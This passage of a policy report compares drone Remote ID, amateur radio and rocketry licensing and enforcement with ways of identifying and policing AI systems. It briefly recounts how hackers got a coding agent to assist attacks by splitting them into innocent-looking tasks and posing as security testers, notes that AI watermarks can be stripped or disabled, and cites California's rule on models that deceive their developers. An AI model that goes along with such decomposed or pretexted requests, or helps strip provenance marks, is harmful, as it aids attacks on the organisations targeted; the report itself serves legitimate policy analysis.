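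An officer who wanted a drone operator's name still had to ask an agent in the FAA's Law Enforcement Assistance Program. In January 2024 there were 25 of these agents for the whole country. They typically replied within 48 hours, while FAA survey figures suggest that a hobbyist's average flight lasts about 13 minutes. All seven law enforcement agencies that GAO asked said that going through an agent would significantly delay their response. The FAA was also giving about 6,000 of its safety inspectors and technicians access to the registry, but it had not yet told them how to use it or told the police that these employees could help.

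The FAA has since built a lookup service called DiSCVR. *FAA's DiSCVR System Helps Law Enforcement Identify Drones in Flight* (McNabb, 2026) introduced it to the trade press in March. An authorised user types in the serial number from the broadcast, or the registration number from a drone on the ground. The service searches the registry and the records of LAANC, the automated system that gives drone pilots permission to fly near airports. If it finds a match, it returns the owner's name, phone number and address, according to Autonomy Global's *DiSCVR*. This would cut the delay that police complained of to the time it takes to type a number.

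The FAA says that most police still look up a drone's Remote ID through an intermediary, either one of the FAA's own agents or a fusion centre, which is an office where federal and local agencies share intelligence. An agency that wants direct access needs a sponsor in the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), usually a local agent of the Federal Air Marshal Service, and DHS then decides what each user may do.

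By May 2026 GAO had closed two of its four recommendations. It counted the one about teaching police to use Remote ID as done after the FAA showed it slides from a conference in Williamsburg, Virginia, which is weak evidence in a country with about 18,000 police agencies. The phone app that DHS was supposed to build for officers by August 2025 was still an open item. The Justice Department, which includes the FBI, had decided not to take part in the lookup service and had no direct access to the FAA's drone records.

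The main benefit of a lookup, as the FAA describes it, is that officers can quickly rule out lawful pilots and concentrate on the rest. A search that finds nothing does not show that a drone is illegal, because some flights need no registration. The system is therefore best at clearing people who follow the rules, and police still know almost nothing about the drones that remain.

### Serial numbers that lead nowhere

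The lookup works only if owners have recorded the right number. In December 2025 Jonathan Rupprecht, an aviation lawyer, tested whether they had, using a copy of an FAA registry, and published the results on the website of his practice, Rupprecht Law. Remote ID serial numbers begin with a manufacturer code, which is 1581F for the Chinese maker DJI. For every registered aircraft made by DJI, XAG, Talos or EA Vision, Rupprecht compared the start of the serial number with the codes in the FAA's list of accepted Remote ID equipment.

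Of 7,459 aircraft, 4,630 did not carry the code of a drone with built-in Remote ID. Owners of these aircraft can comply by adding a module and recording its number, but only 18 of the aircraft had a module number on record. The other 4,612, or 62% of the total, appeared to break the rule.

That percentage does not apply to American drones in general. Rupprecht used the older registry for aircraft with tail numbers, which also holds drones too heavy to register on the FAA's drone website, many of them crop sprayers. Most ordinary camera drones are registered on the website, whose records he did not examine. He picked the four makes because he deals with them daily. One of them, EA Vision, had no accepted Remote ID equipment at the time, so he had no code to look for.

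A serial number on a form also can't establish what a drone transmits. Rupprecht suspects that many owners copied the number on the airframe instead of the Remote ID number. Some of those drones may broadcast properly, but an officer who looked up the broadcast would find no match. A drone with the right number on file may also have a broken transmitter. Rupprecht had argued against the Remote ID rule in court, but he proposes stricter enforcement and wants the FAA to refuse to approve spray drones until the manufacturer has proved that Remote ID works. He published his data and asked readers to check them.

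The 18 modules are the most important figure because they show how few buyers complied when they had to buy and record a module separately. Compliance was far higher when the manufacturer had built Remote ID into the drone, though a farmer who bought one of those drones may not have known he was complying.

### False broadcasts

Someone who means harm can fly a drone that broadcasts nothing or one that broadcasts false information. Remote ID messages carry no proof of origin, so an observer cannot tell whether a message came from the drone it describes. Veara, Moy and colleagues (2025), in *TBRD*, describe how an attacker with cheap radio equipment could record an innocent pilot's broadcast and replay it beside a stadium during a flight ban, leading police to the pilot. The attacker could also use a copied identity to make a drone smuggling goods into a prison look compliant. *Remote ID Spoofing-Aware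 Trajectory Planning for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026) warns that false broadcasts could cause collisions, because drones may come to use one another's broadcasts to keep apart.

Veara and colleagues built a prototype that protects against forged messages using a method from Europe's Galileo navigation satellites. Before a flight, the pilot's phone generates a chain of secret keys and registers a fingerprint of the chain with a trusted online service. The drone attaches to each message a short code computed from the message and a secret key, then reveals the key a moment later. Anyone who recorded the message can use the key to check the code, but a forger cannot use it to fake new messages because receivers no longer accept fresh messages made with that key. The drone needed about 10 milliseconds to protect a message this way. A conventional digital signature took 1.2 seconds, which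 is too slow when the rule requires a message every second.

American rules do not require such a check. The technical standard that manufacturers follow includes an optional one, but it only works while the observer has an internet connection. Removing a drone's transmitter would defeat either scheme.

### Privacy and *Brennan v. Dickson*

Remote ID lets the public as well as the police locate a drone pilot. A stranger who dislikes drones can use the same app as an officer and walk up to the person holding the controls. Radio amateurs accept that any listener can use their call signs to learn their names and home addresses, but a call sign does not give their position.

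Tyler Brennan, an Air Force pilot who owns a racing-drone shop, asked the federal appeals court in Washington to strike down the Remote ID rule. He argued that it was a warrantless search that violated the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, because it let the government carry out "tracking of everyone, everywhere, all the time". His best precedents were two Supreme Court rulings against the police, one for collecting 127 days of a suspect's phone locations and the other for tracking a suspect's car by GPS for 28 days.

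The court rejected Brennan's challenge in July 2022. In *Brennan v. Dickson*, Judge Cornelia Pillard (2022) asked "what could be private about flying a drone in the open air". Brennan had attacked the whole rule rather than a particular use of it, so he had to show that no application of it could be lawful. Pillard gave three reasons why he had not shown this. The rule required people to install equipment but did not authorise anyone to monitor them. Flights were short and the signal was local, so the government had no central place to collect it, and the FAA had said it would not store the data. Finally, the broadcast contained no name, and only the FAA could match a serial number to an owner, for aviation safety and security.

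The third reason has weakened since the ruling because the safeguard on which the court relied is now much looser. In September 2023 the FAA amended its privacy notice to let federal, state and local agencies have registration records when investigating possible violations of any law they enforce. Pillard had foreseen that such a change would need public notice, which the FAA gave. The second reason also has a gap, because the FAA's promise not to keep the broadcasts does not bind anybody else with a receiver. Researchers already use networks of Remote ID sensors to measure illegal flying. The court left room for later challenges to particular uses, and a pilot who could show that a police force had logged her flights for months would have a better case than Brennan did.

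Some privacy advocates sided with the FAA. Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, acknowledged that an activist filming the police could lose her anonymity, which he called a real loss. He still thought number plates for drones "not unreasonable", because people on the ground have privacy too and ought to be able to find out whose camera is over their garden. He also welcomed the switch from internet tracking to local broadcast, because the original plan would have let private companies see every drone in the country while giving the public no access to that information.

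Stanley had doubts about one feature, the session ID, a temporary code that a drone could broadcast in place of its serial number. It would protect a journalist from anyone compiling a record of her flights, but it would also protect police forces and delivery companies, which he thought should generally not be allowed to use it. The regulations permit session IDs, but the FAA was still describing them as a future option in March 2025.

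### Identifiers for AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, such as visiting websites, filling in forms and running code. When an agent visits a website, the site receives an internet address, often that of a data centre, and a line of text naming the visiting software. Any program can give any name there. If an agent floods a small shop with fake orders, the shopkeeper may have no way to find out who is running it or whom to ask to stop it.

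In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving an identifier to each running instance of an AI system, down to a single chat session. Anyone dealing with an instance could use its identifier to look up information such as the system's safety certifications or whom to contact when it malfunctions. Chan and colleagues thought identifiers would be most worthwhile for systems that spend money or contact people. Other researchers have proposed digital credentials that show which person authorised an agent and what it may do on that person's behalf.

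Companies have deployed a limited form of operator identification for AI agents. When OpenAI released its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, the agent cryptographically signed its requests to websites. A site can check the signature against a key that OpenAI publishes and be confident that the request came from OpenAI's service. This is stronger evidence than a Remote ID message, which anyone can forge. Like a drone's serial number, the signature does not name the user, so a website has to ask OpenAI which account sent the agent.

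But nothing requires an agent to carry a signature. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can have it identify itself to websites as an ordinary browser. Websites could turn away unsigned agents, and a bank or a ticket seller might find that worthwhile, though they would first have to distinguish those agents from human visitors. That gets harder as agents get better at using a browser.

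### Provider logs

Using a hosted AI model leaves a more complete record than flying a drone, launching a rocket or operating an amateur radio does. Every request reaches the provider under an account, and the provider can record both the request and the answer. OpenAI, for example, has by default kept requests sent through its API for up to 30 days to look for abuse, though some business customers can arrange for it to keep nothing.

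Such records have exposed deliberate misuse. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers whom it judged to be working for the Chinese state had used its coding agent against about 30 organisations. It had noticed suspicious activity in September, traced the accounts, closed them and warned the victims. The hackers had got as far as they did by breaking the attack into small tasks that looked innocent individually, and by telling the model it was doing security testing for a legitimate firm. Their messages were all in plain language but still hid the purpose of the attack. The amateur radio rule against ciphers has the same limit, since it ensures only that listeners can understand the words.

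The privacy objection that failed in *Brennan* is far more serious for AI chat logs. Remote ID reveals where someone stood for 13 minutes, while a chat log may contain a person's medical worries, drafts of a resignation letter and questions about a marriage, all kept in a central store that courts can reach. In May 2025 a judge hearing *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had deleted themselves. The order stayed in force for several months, and most of the people whose chats it covered had no part in the lawsuit.

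### Marks on AI output

A third kind of identifier marks an AI system's output. Google adds a hidden watermark called SynthID to text from its Gemini models. A language model writes by choosing each word, or piece of a word, from several plausible candidates, and the watermark uses a secret key to tilt those choices slightly. Readers don't notice the tilts, but a detector with the key can add them up over a long enough passage and estimate whether the text came from the model. Google tested the method on nearly 20 million Gemini responses and found no loss of quality in users' ratings. The watermark works poorly on short factual answers, where the model has little choice of words, and thorough rewriting or translation weakens it.

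Several companies attach a signed record to image files naming the tool that made the image. A screenshot does not copy the record, and many social networks have removed it from uploaded files. Watermarks in the image itself survive more handling, but the user of an open-weight model can often switch them off. Stable Diffusion, an image model that anyone could download from 2022, came with a program that added an invisible watermark, which users could turn off by disabling a single line of code.

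China has required both visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, and the European Union's AI Act includes a duty to mark it in machine-readable form. These laws apply mainly to companies, as the Remote ID rule applies mainly to drone makers, so most ordinary users' content will probably be marked without any effort on their part. The marks generally identify the tool but not the person using it, so a forged photograph with its watermark intact would lead an investigator to a company, which may not have kept a log. An unmarked picture could come from a camera, from a model that never added a mark, or from someone who removed it.

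## Measured rule-breaking and enforcement

Drones transmit their position by radio, so researchers can monitor flights without the pilots knowing. Since 2019, a team led by Ryan Wallace of Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University in Florida has compared drone flights near airports with what the rules allowed.

The team could check two rules well. The first generally requires drones to stay below 400 feet. The second requires pilots to get the FAA's permission to fly in the controlled airspace around many airports, which most do through an automated system called LAANC. For these permissions, the FAA divides the airspace around an airport into squares about half a mile across and sets a maximum altitude for each. The maximum usually falls in steps towards the runways, where it can reach zero.

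### Flights without permission

Wallace, Robbins and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating LAANC Utilization & Compliance for Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, monitored the Daytona Beach area for 30 days in 2019. They detected 271 flights in controlled airspace and could match only 19 (7.0%) to a LAANC approval. Ninety-three flights (34.3%) went above the mapped altitude for their location, and 41 of those went above 500 feet. The equipment could detect only DJI drones. The FAA had opened LAANC to hobbyists only that July, so many hobbyists had probably never heard of it.

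Universities in the ASSURE research alliance then carried out a larger study for the FAA, usually known by its project number, A50. For *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), the team placed seven Remote ID receivers at five sites, four in Indiana and one in Daytona Beach, between November 2023 and November 2024. At three of the sites, it could compare flights with LAANC records.

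| Site and year | Flights in mapped airspace | Matched to a LAANC approval | Above the mapped altitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daytona Beach, 2019 | 271 | 7% | 34% |
| Daytona Beach, 2024 | 335 | 53% | 48% |
| Terre Haute, 2023–24 | 376 | 32% | 26% |
| Columbus, Indiana, 2023–24 | 409 | 19% | 53% |

(For Columbus the researchers print a count of 33 matched flights, but their percentage and their count of unmatched flights both imply 76.)

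Daytona Beach pilots seem to have become much more likely to ask for permission to fly, but less likely to stay within the altitude limit that came with it. However, the two Daytona counts used different equipment, and a few busy operators can greatly change the results in a sample of 300 flights.

An unmatched flight may still have been legal, because a pilot can also get permission directly from the FAA. Just south of the Daytona runways, for example, someone regularly flew a drone over the building site of an Amazon warehouse, inside a neat trapezoid and with a published notice to other pilots. Embry-Riddle also holds FAA waivers for its own flights beside the airport. The share of unmatched flights is therefore an upper limit on unauthorised flying among the drones that the receivers detected. LAANC approvals clustered at the outer edge of the airport zones, while the flights themselves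 clustered closer to the runways. Some pilots may have flown there without asking for permission, though special permissions might also explain the difference.

### Flights above 400 feet

The A50 team had altitude data for 6,037 flights. Of these, 573 peaked between 400 and 500 feet and another 781 went higher, so about 22% exceeded the usual 400-foot limit.

Most pilots appear to know the altitude limit. Of the flights recorded, 1,441 peaked in the 50 feet just below it, more than in any other band, and only 410 peaked in the 50 feet just above, although a limit set in the drone's app would produce the same pattern. Many of those 410 flights may have been legal, since the Remote ID rule tolerates errors of up to 150 feet in the altitude a drone reports. Errors of that size can also hide violations, but they can't explain the 603 flights that peaked above 600 feet. Of these, 51 peaked between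 1,600 and 1,650 feet, which is about as high as DJI's software allows.

Some high flights were lawful for other reasons. A commercial pilot inspecting a mast may fly up to 400 feet above its top. The researchers examined 88 flights near tall structures in Fishers, Indiana, and found none that broke this rule. Other high flights may have had waivers, but Embry-Riddle acknowledged in a release carried by Runway Girl Network, *Embry-Riddle study warns of drone risks to aircraft*, that the study could not identify them. The researchers also assumed that each drone took off from ground level, so one launched from a rooftop would look lower than it was.

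Altitude is only a rough guide to danger. On 30 December 2023 a drone flying at about 180 to 200 feet, well below the 400-foot limit, struck a sightseeing helicopter carrying three passengers near the Daytona flea market. The helicopter landed safely. The drone's pilot was reportedly filming for a construction company.

A follow-up project, A83, uses 166 receivers at 64 locations. DroneXL, a drone news site, reported from the project's 2025 annual report that 58% of flights in mapped airspace went above the mapped altitude and that 5.3% of operations took place above 500 feet. The corresponding A50 figures were 43%, pooled across the three airports, and 12.9% of flights. These differences don't show a trend, because the sites differ and DroneXL's summary leaves unclear whether "operations" means flights or flying time. ASSURE's *Analyze Drone Traffic* also calls the findings preliminary and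 mentions problems with the quality of the data.

### What the receivers miss

A Remote ID receiver can't detect a drone that isn't broadcasting. In April 2025 the FAA told the A50 team that owners had listed Remote ID equipment for 50% of commercial registrations (207,665 of 415,095) and 31% of recreational ones (139,166 of 456,169). Some of the rest didn't need it, for example because the owner flew only at a club field. Others were breaking the Remote ID rule, and a pilot who ignores one rule is probably more likely to ignore another. Missing these pilots makes pilots as a group look better behaved than they are, while the lawful exceptions make them look worse, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

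The receivers also have short range. Two-thirds of the messages collected in A50 came from within a mile of a receiver. The team put its receivers where it could get access, which ruled out the big hub airports.

Deliberate misuse hardly appears in these data. One flight in Terre Haute began at a fast-food restaurant, crossed a federal prison and went on over the county jail. The researchers called it suspect but cautioned that a flight near a prison isn't necessarily illegal. A careful smuggler would have switched off the drone's broadcast and would not appear in the data. The studies mostly measure the conduct of ordinary owners, a sizeable minority of whom fly higher or closer to an airport than they should.

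### Fines, suspensions and one wildfire

The FAA contacts very few of these pilots. In February 2026 the FAA (2026) announced that it had fined the operators of 18 flights made between 2023 and 2025. The fines ranged from $1,771 to $36,770, against a legal maximum of $75,000 per violation. It had also suspended or revoked the certificates of eight remote pilots in 2025. The FAA (2024) had earlier announced $341,413 in proposed fines against 27 people over 21 months, an average of $12,645 each. One of the 27 had flown a drone so close to a sheriff's helicopter in Florida that its crew abandoned the search for a burglary suspect.

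Every example the FAA gave in 2026 involved a public event, an emergency, an accident or Mar-a-Lago, the president's Florida home. These are situations where police were already present or somebody was bound to complain. The FAA gave no example of a fine for flying at 700 feet over an empty field.

According to DroneXL (2026), none of the people fined held a remote pilot certificate, and none had registered their drone when required. The FAA found them without using its own records. The heaviest penalties have gone to people who kept breaking the rules or meant harm. DroneXL lists a $270,000 fine for a Colorado property developer who used drones to harass homeless people, and a permanent flying ban for a Philadelphia pilot after years of violations.

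Until this year the FAA usually dealt with careless drone pilots through education, according to *FAA Establishes New Policy Aimed at Increasing Enforcement Actions*, an alert from the American Association of Airport Executives. In January 2026, following an order from President Trump, the agency told its staff to take legal action whenever a drone endangered the public, violated an airspace restriction or furthered another crime.

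The FCC opens few formal cases against radio amateurs, and volunteers do much of its monitoring. Its best-known recent case began during a wildfire near Elk River, Idaho, in July 2021, when a licensed amateur transmitted on a frequency that the US Forest Service was using to direct firefighting aircraft. He said he was warning the crews about a hazard near radio equipment. A fire official had to leave his post and drive to the airstrip to make him stop. In November 2022 the FCC proposed a fine of $34,000, nearly three times the FAA's average for drone pilots. The man had passed an exam and apparently believed he was helping, so the case doesn't fit well as either careless or deliberate misuse.

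### Seizures at the 2026 World Cup

For six weeks in the summer of 2026, drone pilots in 11 American cities faced much stricter enforcement than usual. On World Cup match days, the FAA closed the airspace within three nautical miles of each stadium, up to 3,000 feet, according to Reuters' *US agencies have seized more than 700 drones near World Cup sites* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned clients that violators could face a year in prison, a $100,000 criminal fine, a $75,000 civil penalty and the loss of the drone.

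Federal agencies seized more than 700 drones during the World Cup, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Celebrates Successful Counter-Drone Efforts* (2026). The FBI detected more than 1,600 drones trying to enter the zones, according to Putman's *FBI agents seized more than 700 illegal drones during World Cup* (2026), so a little under half of the detected drones were seized. The share was higher in Kansas City early in the tournament, where Small Wars Journal's *Counter-UAS Operations at the World Cup* (2026) reports 22 drones detected, 16 seized and at least five federal citations.

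Few of the pilots meant any harm. *Drone seizures and arrests for flying too close to World Cup events* (Skores, 2026) reported that one of the first to face charges, a 26-year-old Texan, had been trying to film a church in Houston on the opening day. In *Playbook or Rental?*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, described the most likely threat as "carelessness at volume". Seizures passed 500 by early July and 700 by mid-July, so weeks of news coverage had not persuaded everyone to keep their drones on the ground.

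The organisers feared a rarer kind of pilot, one planning an attack. In June, prosecutors charged five men with plotting to fly drones carrying explosives over a martial arts event at the White House. Such a plot would not appear in a count of drones in restricted airspace until someone launched one.

This level of enforcement was possible only because Congress had changed the law. Until December 2025, only a handful of federal agencies could legally bring down a drone, and they could not keep up. CSIS reports that stadiums and other venues had asked for federal help against drones 121,000 times since 2018 and received it 77 times. The SAFER SKIES Act extended the power to trained state and local officers, and the rule implementing it came out on 1 July, halfway through the tournament. Because federal law forbids wilfully jamming radio signals, the FCC then ruled that officers acting under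 the new act would not be breaking that ban, as sUAS News' *FCC Takes Quick Action to Support Implementation of SAFER SKIES Act* (2026) explained.

The federal government gave the host cities and states $250 million for counter-drone equipment, or about $350,000 for each drone seized. That figure somewhat overstates the cost per seizure, since the equipment will outlast the tournament. But the FBI had trained only about 60 state and local officers for all 11 cities, and nobody could keep up that effort around every airport in the country.

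### The arithmetic of deterrence

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker proposed that a person tempted to break a rule weighs the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it. The drone figures allow a rough estimate of this expected penalty.

At the three A50 airports, the receivers detected 478 flights above the mapped altitude while LAANC issued 4,464 approvals, or about 107 for every 1,000 approvals. LAANC issued 688,716 approvals nationwide in the first 11 months of 2025. If the same ratio held everywhere, about 74,000 flights would have gone above the mapped altitude in that time. The FAA's announcement for 2025 covers 26 penalties of all kinds, or one for roughly every 2,800 of those flights. At the average proposed fine of $12,645, that is about $4.50 in fines per flight above the mapped altitude.

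The estimate extrapolates from three airports in two states and could easily be wrong by a factor of five. Flights with special permission make the estimated risk of a penalty too low. Flights that the receivers missed make it too high, as does counting all 26 penalties, most of which had nothing to do with altitude near airports. Even if the true figure were ten times as large, it would be less than a parking ticket in many cities.

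The table shows what happens when one of the two factors changes.

| Situation | Chance of a penalty | Penalty | Expected cost per violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA enforcement in 2025 | 1 in 2,800 | $12,645 (average) | About $4.50 |
| Same chance, maximum fine every time | 1 in 2,800 | $75,000 | About $27 |
| Many more pilots caught, smallest 2025 fine | 1 in 100 | $1,771 | About $18 |
| Detected near a World Cup venue | 44 in 100 | Loss of a $1,000 drone | About $440 |

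The higher chance of a small fine in the third row would probably deter people more than the maximum fine in the second, although Becker's sum ranks them the other way, at $18 against $27. Daniel Nagin, a criminologist at Carnegie Mellon University, concluded in a 2013 review of the research that the risk of being caught deters crime far more reliably than the severity of the punishment. This is probably because people give little weight to remote and improbable penalties, however large. Most of the research covers crimes such as burglary and drink-driving, so applying it to hobbyists is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one.

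The chance of a penalty is small even when somebody notices the drone. According to Autonomy Global's *Certified Isn't the Same as Competent*, the FAA received 1,860 reports of drone sightings over a year. Twenty-six penalties would amount to 1.4% of them. Some sightings are mistakes, so there are fewer real offenders than reports. In April 2026 the crew of a United Airlines jet reported hitting a drone at 3,000 feet near San Diego, but neither the airline nor the FAA found physical evidence of a collision.

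The FAA now seems to be accepting lighter penalties in order to settle cases faster. Under a policy published in the Federal Register in April 2026, it can send a first-time offender a notice with a much reduced fine or suspension. The pilot has ten days to accept, which means admitting the violation and giving up the right to appeal. Anyone who refuses goes through the ordinary process, which can take years. One of the fines announced in February 2026 was for a flight in April 2023. The scheme, called DETER, excludes armed drones, drug smuggling and other serious cases. It began with selected places and times when the FAA expected many flights, including the World Cup.

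The policy's stated aim is to deter "clueless, careless, and criminal violations". Clueless pilots are the hardest to deter with penalties, since a penalty they have never heard of can't affect their decision. An on-screen warning before take-off would probably have done more than any fine to deter the man filming a church in Houston.

### Banned AI accounts

AI companies enforce their rules mainly by closing accounts. The provider of a hosted model can detect misuse far more often than the FAA can detect violations, and it can act without a court or investigator. But a banned customer might lose only a $20 monthly subscription, and can come back with a new email address or go to a competitor. By Becker's calculation, that customer's expected penalty is about $20 even if detection is certain.

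Bans still help because they interrupt what the user was doing, much as seizing a drone removes it from the air over a stadium even if its owner buys another the next day. The interruption lasts longer when the company recognises the person on their return, which the identity checks described earlier help it do.

Companies publish reports on the misuse they stop. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic reported that about 24,000 fraudulent accounts had exchanged more than 16 million messages with its models, or about 670 each. Figures like these can't show how many similar accounts a company missed, and a rise in bans could mean more misuse or better detection.

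OpenAI's report of the same month describes activity that a provider normally can't see and that the company discovered by accident. OpenAI had banned a user linked to Chinese law enforcement. ChatGPT had refused to help him plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, but he later asked for help editing a progress report, from which OpenAI learned that the campaign had gone ahead with other tools. If he had written the progress report himself, OpenAI would have recorded a successful refusal without knowing that the campaign went ahead.

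A company has no record of how people misuse the open-weight models it releases, and it has little to investigate afterwards if it doesn't log a customer's requests. Misuse through a stolen account appears under an innocent customer's name. Attackers can also split a job across several companies' models, so that each company sees only a part that looks harmless.

Wallace's team counted drone flights whether or not anybody punished the pilot, so it could compare the number of violations with the number of penalties. Outsiders can't do the same for a hosted AI model, because the company writes the rules, looks for violations, closes the accounts and decides what to publish. Outside auditors could estimate the rate of misuse by reading a random sample of conversations with the names removed, but people include other details that identify them, so the privacy objection to provider logs would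 apply here too.

### Laws on reporting AI incidents

An American who flies a drone commercially must tell the FAA within ten days about any accident that seriously injures someone or does at least $500 of damage to other people's property. The threshold is low, so the FAA hears about small accidents that might point to a larger problem.

The first state laws on AI incidents set the bar much higher. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train the most powerful models. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law covers four situations:

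- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, and death or injury results
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer outside a test, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely
- a catastrophic risk comes about and does harm

A catastrophe, for these purposes, means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

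Under those definitions, the law would probably not have required Anthropic to report the hacking campaign against about 30 organisations that it uncovered in 2025. Anthropic published that case by choice. The law also does not require a company to say how many accounts it has banned for attempted hacking or for questions about weapons, which is the closest equivalent to a count of drones above 500 feet.

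New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. It allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Both laws define the largest developers as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of their revenue, like a fine of under $100 for a person earning $50,000. A company that wanted to hide an incident would worry more about its own staff, whom the California law protects if they report certain dangers to the authorities.

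Both laws depend on the developer finding out that something has gone wrong. A company that has published a model's weights may learn of an incident from the news, weeks after a stranger downloaded and used the model.

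## Licences: tests of competence and graded privileges

Fines, seizures and account closures come after somebody has broken a rule, whereas a licence requires a check beforehand. A competence licence goes only to people who have shown some knowledge or skill. Its value depends on what candidates must show, what the licence allows them to do, and how well the two match. The match is often loose. For example, an American can pass the exam for flying drones commercially without ever having flown one.

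### The amateur radio ladder

The United States has three classes of amateur radio licence, which are, in ascending order, Technician, General and Amateur Extra. According to ARRL's *Ham Radio Licenses*, the Technician exam has 35 questions on radio theory, regulations and operating practice, and those who pass may use every amateur frequency above 30 megahertz and a little of the short-wave range below it. The General exam has another 35 questions and gives access to part of every amateur band. The Extra exam has 50 more and gives access to all amateur frequencies. The pass mark for each exam is about 74%, and an Extra licence requires passing all three.

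The extra privileges a General licence gives over a Technician licence match the added risk of interference fairly well. Signals above 30 megahertz mostly fade out not far beyond the horizon, so a beginner's mistakes there stay local, while a badly adjusted short-wave station can spoil reception on another continent. The step from General to Extra hardly reflects risk. As a reward for studying, an Extra gains exclusive slices of bands that General holders already use, where a transmitter does no more harm than on neighbouring frequencies. A Technician may transmit with 1,500 watts on most frequencies above 30 megahertz, the same legal maximum as an Extra.

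Volunteers run the exams. FCC staff used to give most of them, but Congress allowed volunteers to take over in 1982 and they began in 1984. Today a team of at least three licensed amateurs holds each session and marks the papers on the spot. A coordinating organisation checks the results and forwards them to the FCC, and the newcomer may transmit as soon as the licence appears in the agency's online database. The FCC can order anyone to sit the exam again, which gives it some protection against lax or dishonest examiners.

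The volunteers draw their questions from public pools. Each pool must hold at least ten times as many questions as the exam, and a committee of the coordinators rewrites it about every four years. A candidate with a good memory can therefore pass without understanding much radio. Dan KB6NU, a blogger and teacher, gives away a Technician study guide, and his website has material for teaching the whole syllabus in a day. The exam is still useful, because memorising which frequencies are off limits may be enough to prevent careless interference.

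The ladder has caused bitter arguments, the worst of them over taking privileges away. In the early 1950s the FCC had given General-class amateurs full use of the short-wave bands. ARRL came to think that they no longer had a reason to improve, and in the 1960s it backed incentive licensing, which the FCC brought in during 1968 and 1969. General holders lost parts of the bands they had used for years to people who had passed a harder exam. Dan KB6NU (2026) writes in *One lump or two (or three)?* that so many of them blamed ARRL that the episode began the organisation's decline. That is one man's view nearly sixty years later, but amateurs still argue about it.

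The FCC was gentler when it cut the number of licence classes from six to three in April 2000. It stopped issuing Novice and Advanced licences but let existing holders keep theirs. Dan KB6NU, an Advanced holder, had hoped for an automatic upgrade to Extra and didn't get it. He passed the Extra exam in 2005, when he started publishing study guides, because he thought nobody would buy an Extra guide from an author without the licence.

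The other major dispute was over Morse code. International rules long required amateurs who used short wave to show that they could send and receive it, which kept out many people who could have run a station safely. The FCC issued its first code-free Technician licences in 1991. A world radio conference dropped the international requirement in 2003, and the FCC abolished its last Morse test in 2007. American amateurs held about 655,000 licences then and 735,304 in April 2026. That rise of about 12% was slightly smaller than the growth in population, so ending the test neither overcrowded the bands nor revived the hobby.

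In 2026 the editor of the newsletter *Zero Retries* reopened the debate over licence classes by proposing to merge Technician and General, promote every current Technician, and replace some of the questions on old-fashioned circuits with ones on digital technology. One member of his discussion group would have a single licence, with separate endorsements for privileges such as high power or encryption. Dan KB6NU objects that a single exam would have to be so hard that many beginners would give up.

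### Three levels of rocket

The two rocketry associations certify people by watching them fly a rocket. They set their three levels by the motor's total impulse, which is its average thrust multiplied by the time it burns. The model-rocket limit is 160 newton-seconds.

| Level | Largest motor (newton-seconds) | What the flyer must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 640 | Fly a rocket with a Level 1 motor while certified members watch |
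| 2 | 5,120 | Pass a written test, then make a witnessed flight with a Level 2 motor |
| 3 | 40,960 | Get the design past experienced reviewers, then make a witnessed flight with a Level 3 motor |

A flight counts only if the parachute works as planned and the rocket lands fit to fly again. Level 3 candidates must also document how they built the rocket and must install a backup for the electronics that release the parachute, since a rocket of that size can easily kill someone. The largest permitted motor has 256 times the impulse of the largest model-rocket motor.

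This test matches the privilege much better than a written exam does, because the candidate does what the certificate allows. But it is still a small sample. A sloppy flyer whose parachutes fail one time in five has an 80% chance of passing at the first attempt, and can try again another weekend if he fails. The witnesses learn whether somebody can fly a rocket safely, but not how often he does. The Level 3 reviewers partly make up for this by looking at how the candidate works.

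### Two drone tests

The United States has two drone tests, and which one a pilot takes depends on why she is flying. Recreational pilots take The Recreational UAS Safety Test, or TRUST, which Congress ordered in 2018 and the FAA launched in 2021. It is free, online and about 23 questions long. A candidate who picks a wrong answer sees an explanation and tries again until she gets it right, so nobody fails. She should carry the completion certificate when she flies. The organisations that give the test keep no record of who took it, so anyone who loses the certificate has to take the test again.

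Commercial drone work requires passing the remote pilot exam, which has 60 questions and a two-hour limit. Candidates take it under supervision at a testing centre and pay about $175. The questions cover airspace charts, weather, drone loading and regulations, and there is no flight test. The pass mark is 70%, and according to FAA statistics, slightly more than four in five candidates pass. Applicants must be at least 16, and the Transportation Security Administration checks them against its security records before the FAA issues a certificate. Pilots then take a free online refresher every two years.

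Purpose is an odd basis for licensing rules. The woman with the camera drone flies the same machine over the same park whether or not an estate agent pays her, and the risk to people below barely changes. If anything, the paid pilot has more reason to be careful, because she has a business to lose. Basing the rules on payment does make it fairly easy to see who they apply to, since paid pilots leave advertisements and invoices.

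### Whether testing changes behaviour

People who have passed a test know things that others don't, at least for a while, but it is much harder to establish whether they behave differently afterwards. Licence counts show only how many people were willing to sit an exam. Remote ID broadcasts contain no information about the pilot's training, so the studies of drones near airports could not use them to distinguish tested pilots from untested ones.

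The FAA's latest list of fines includes no certificate holders, but this is partly because the agency tends to punish those pilots by suspending or revoking their certificates instead.

The FCC ran amateur radio and CB at the same time with much the same staff, which allows a rough comparison of licensing with and without an exam. CB licensing, which had no exam, collapsed in the 1970s, but amateur licensing did not. An amateur who had studied for weeks, and would have to retake the exam after losing the licence, had more to lose by breaking the rules. Other amateurs on the band would also notice a missing call sign. But people willing to study for a radio licence were probably more law-abiding to start with, and lorry drivers dodging speed traps had a motive that amateurs lacked.

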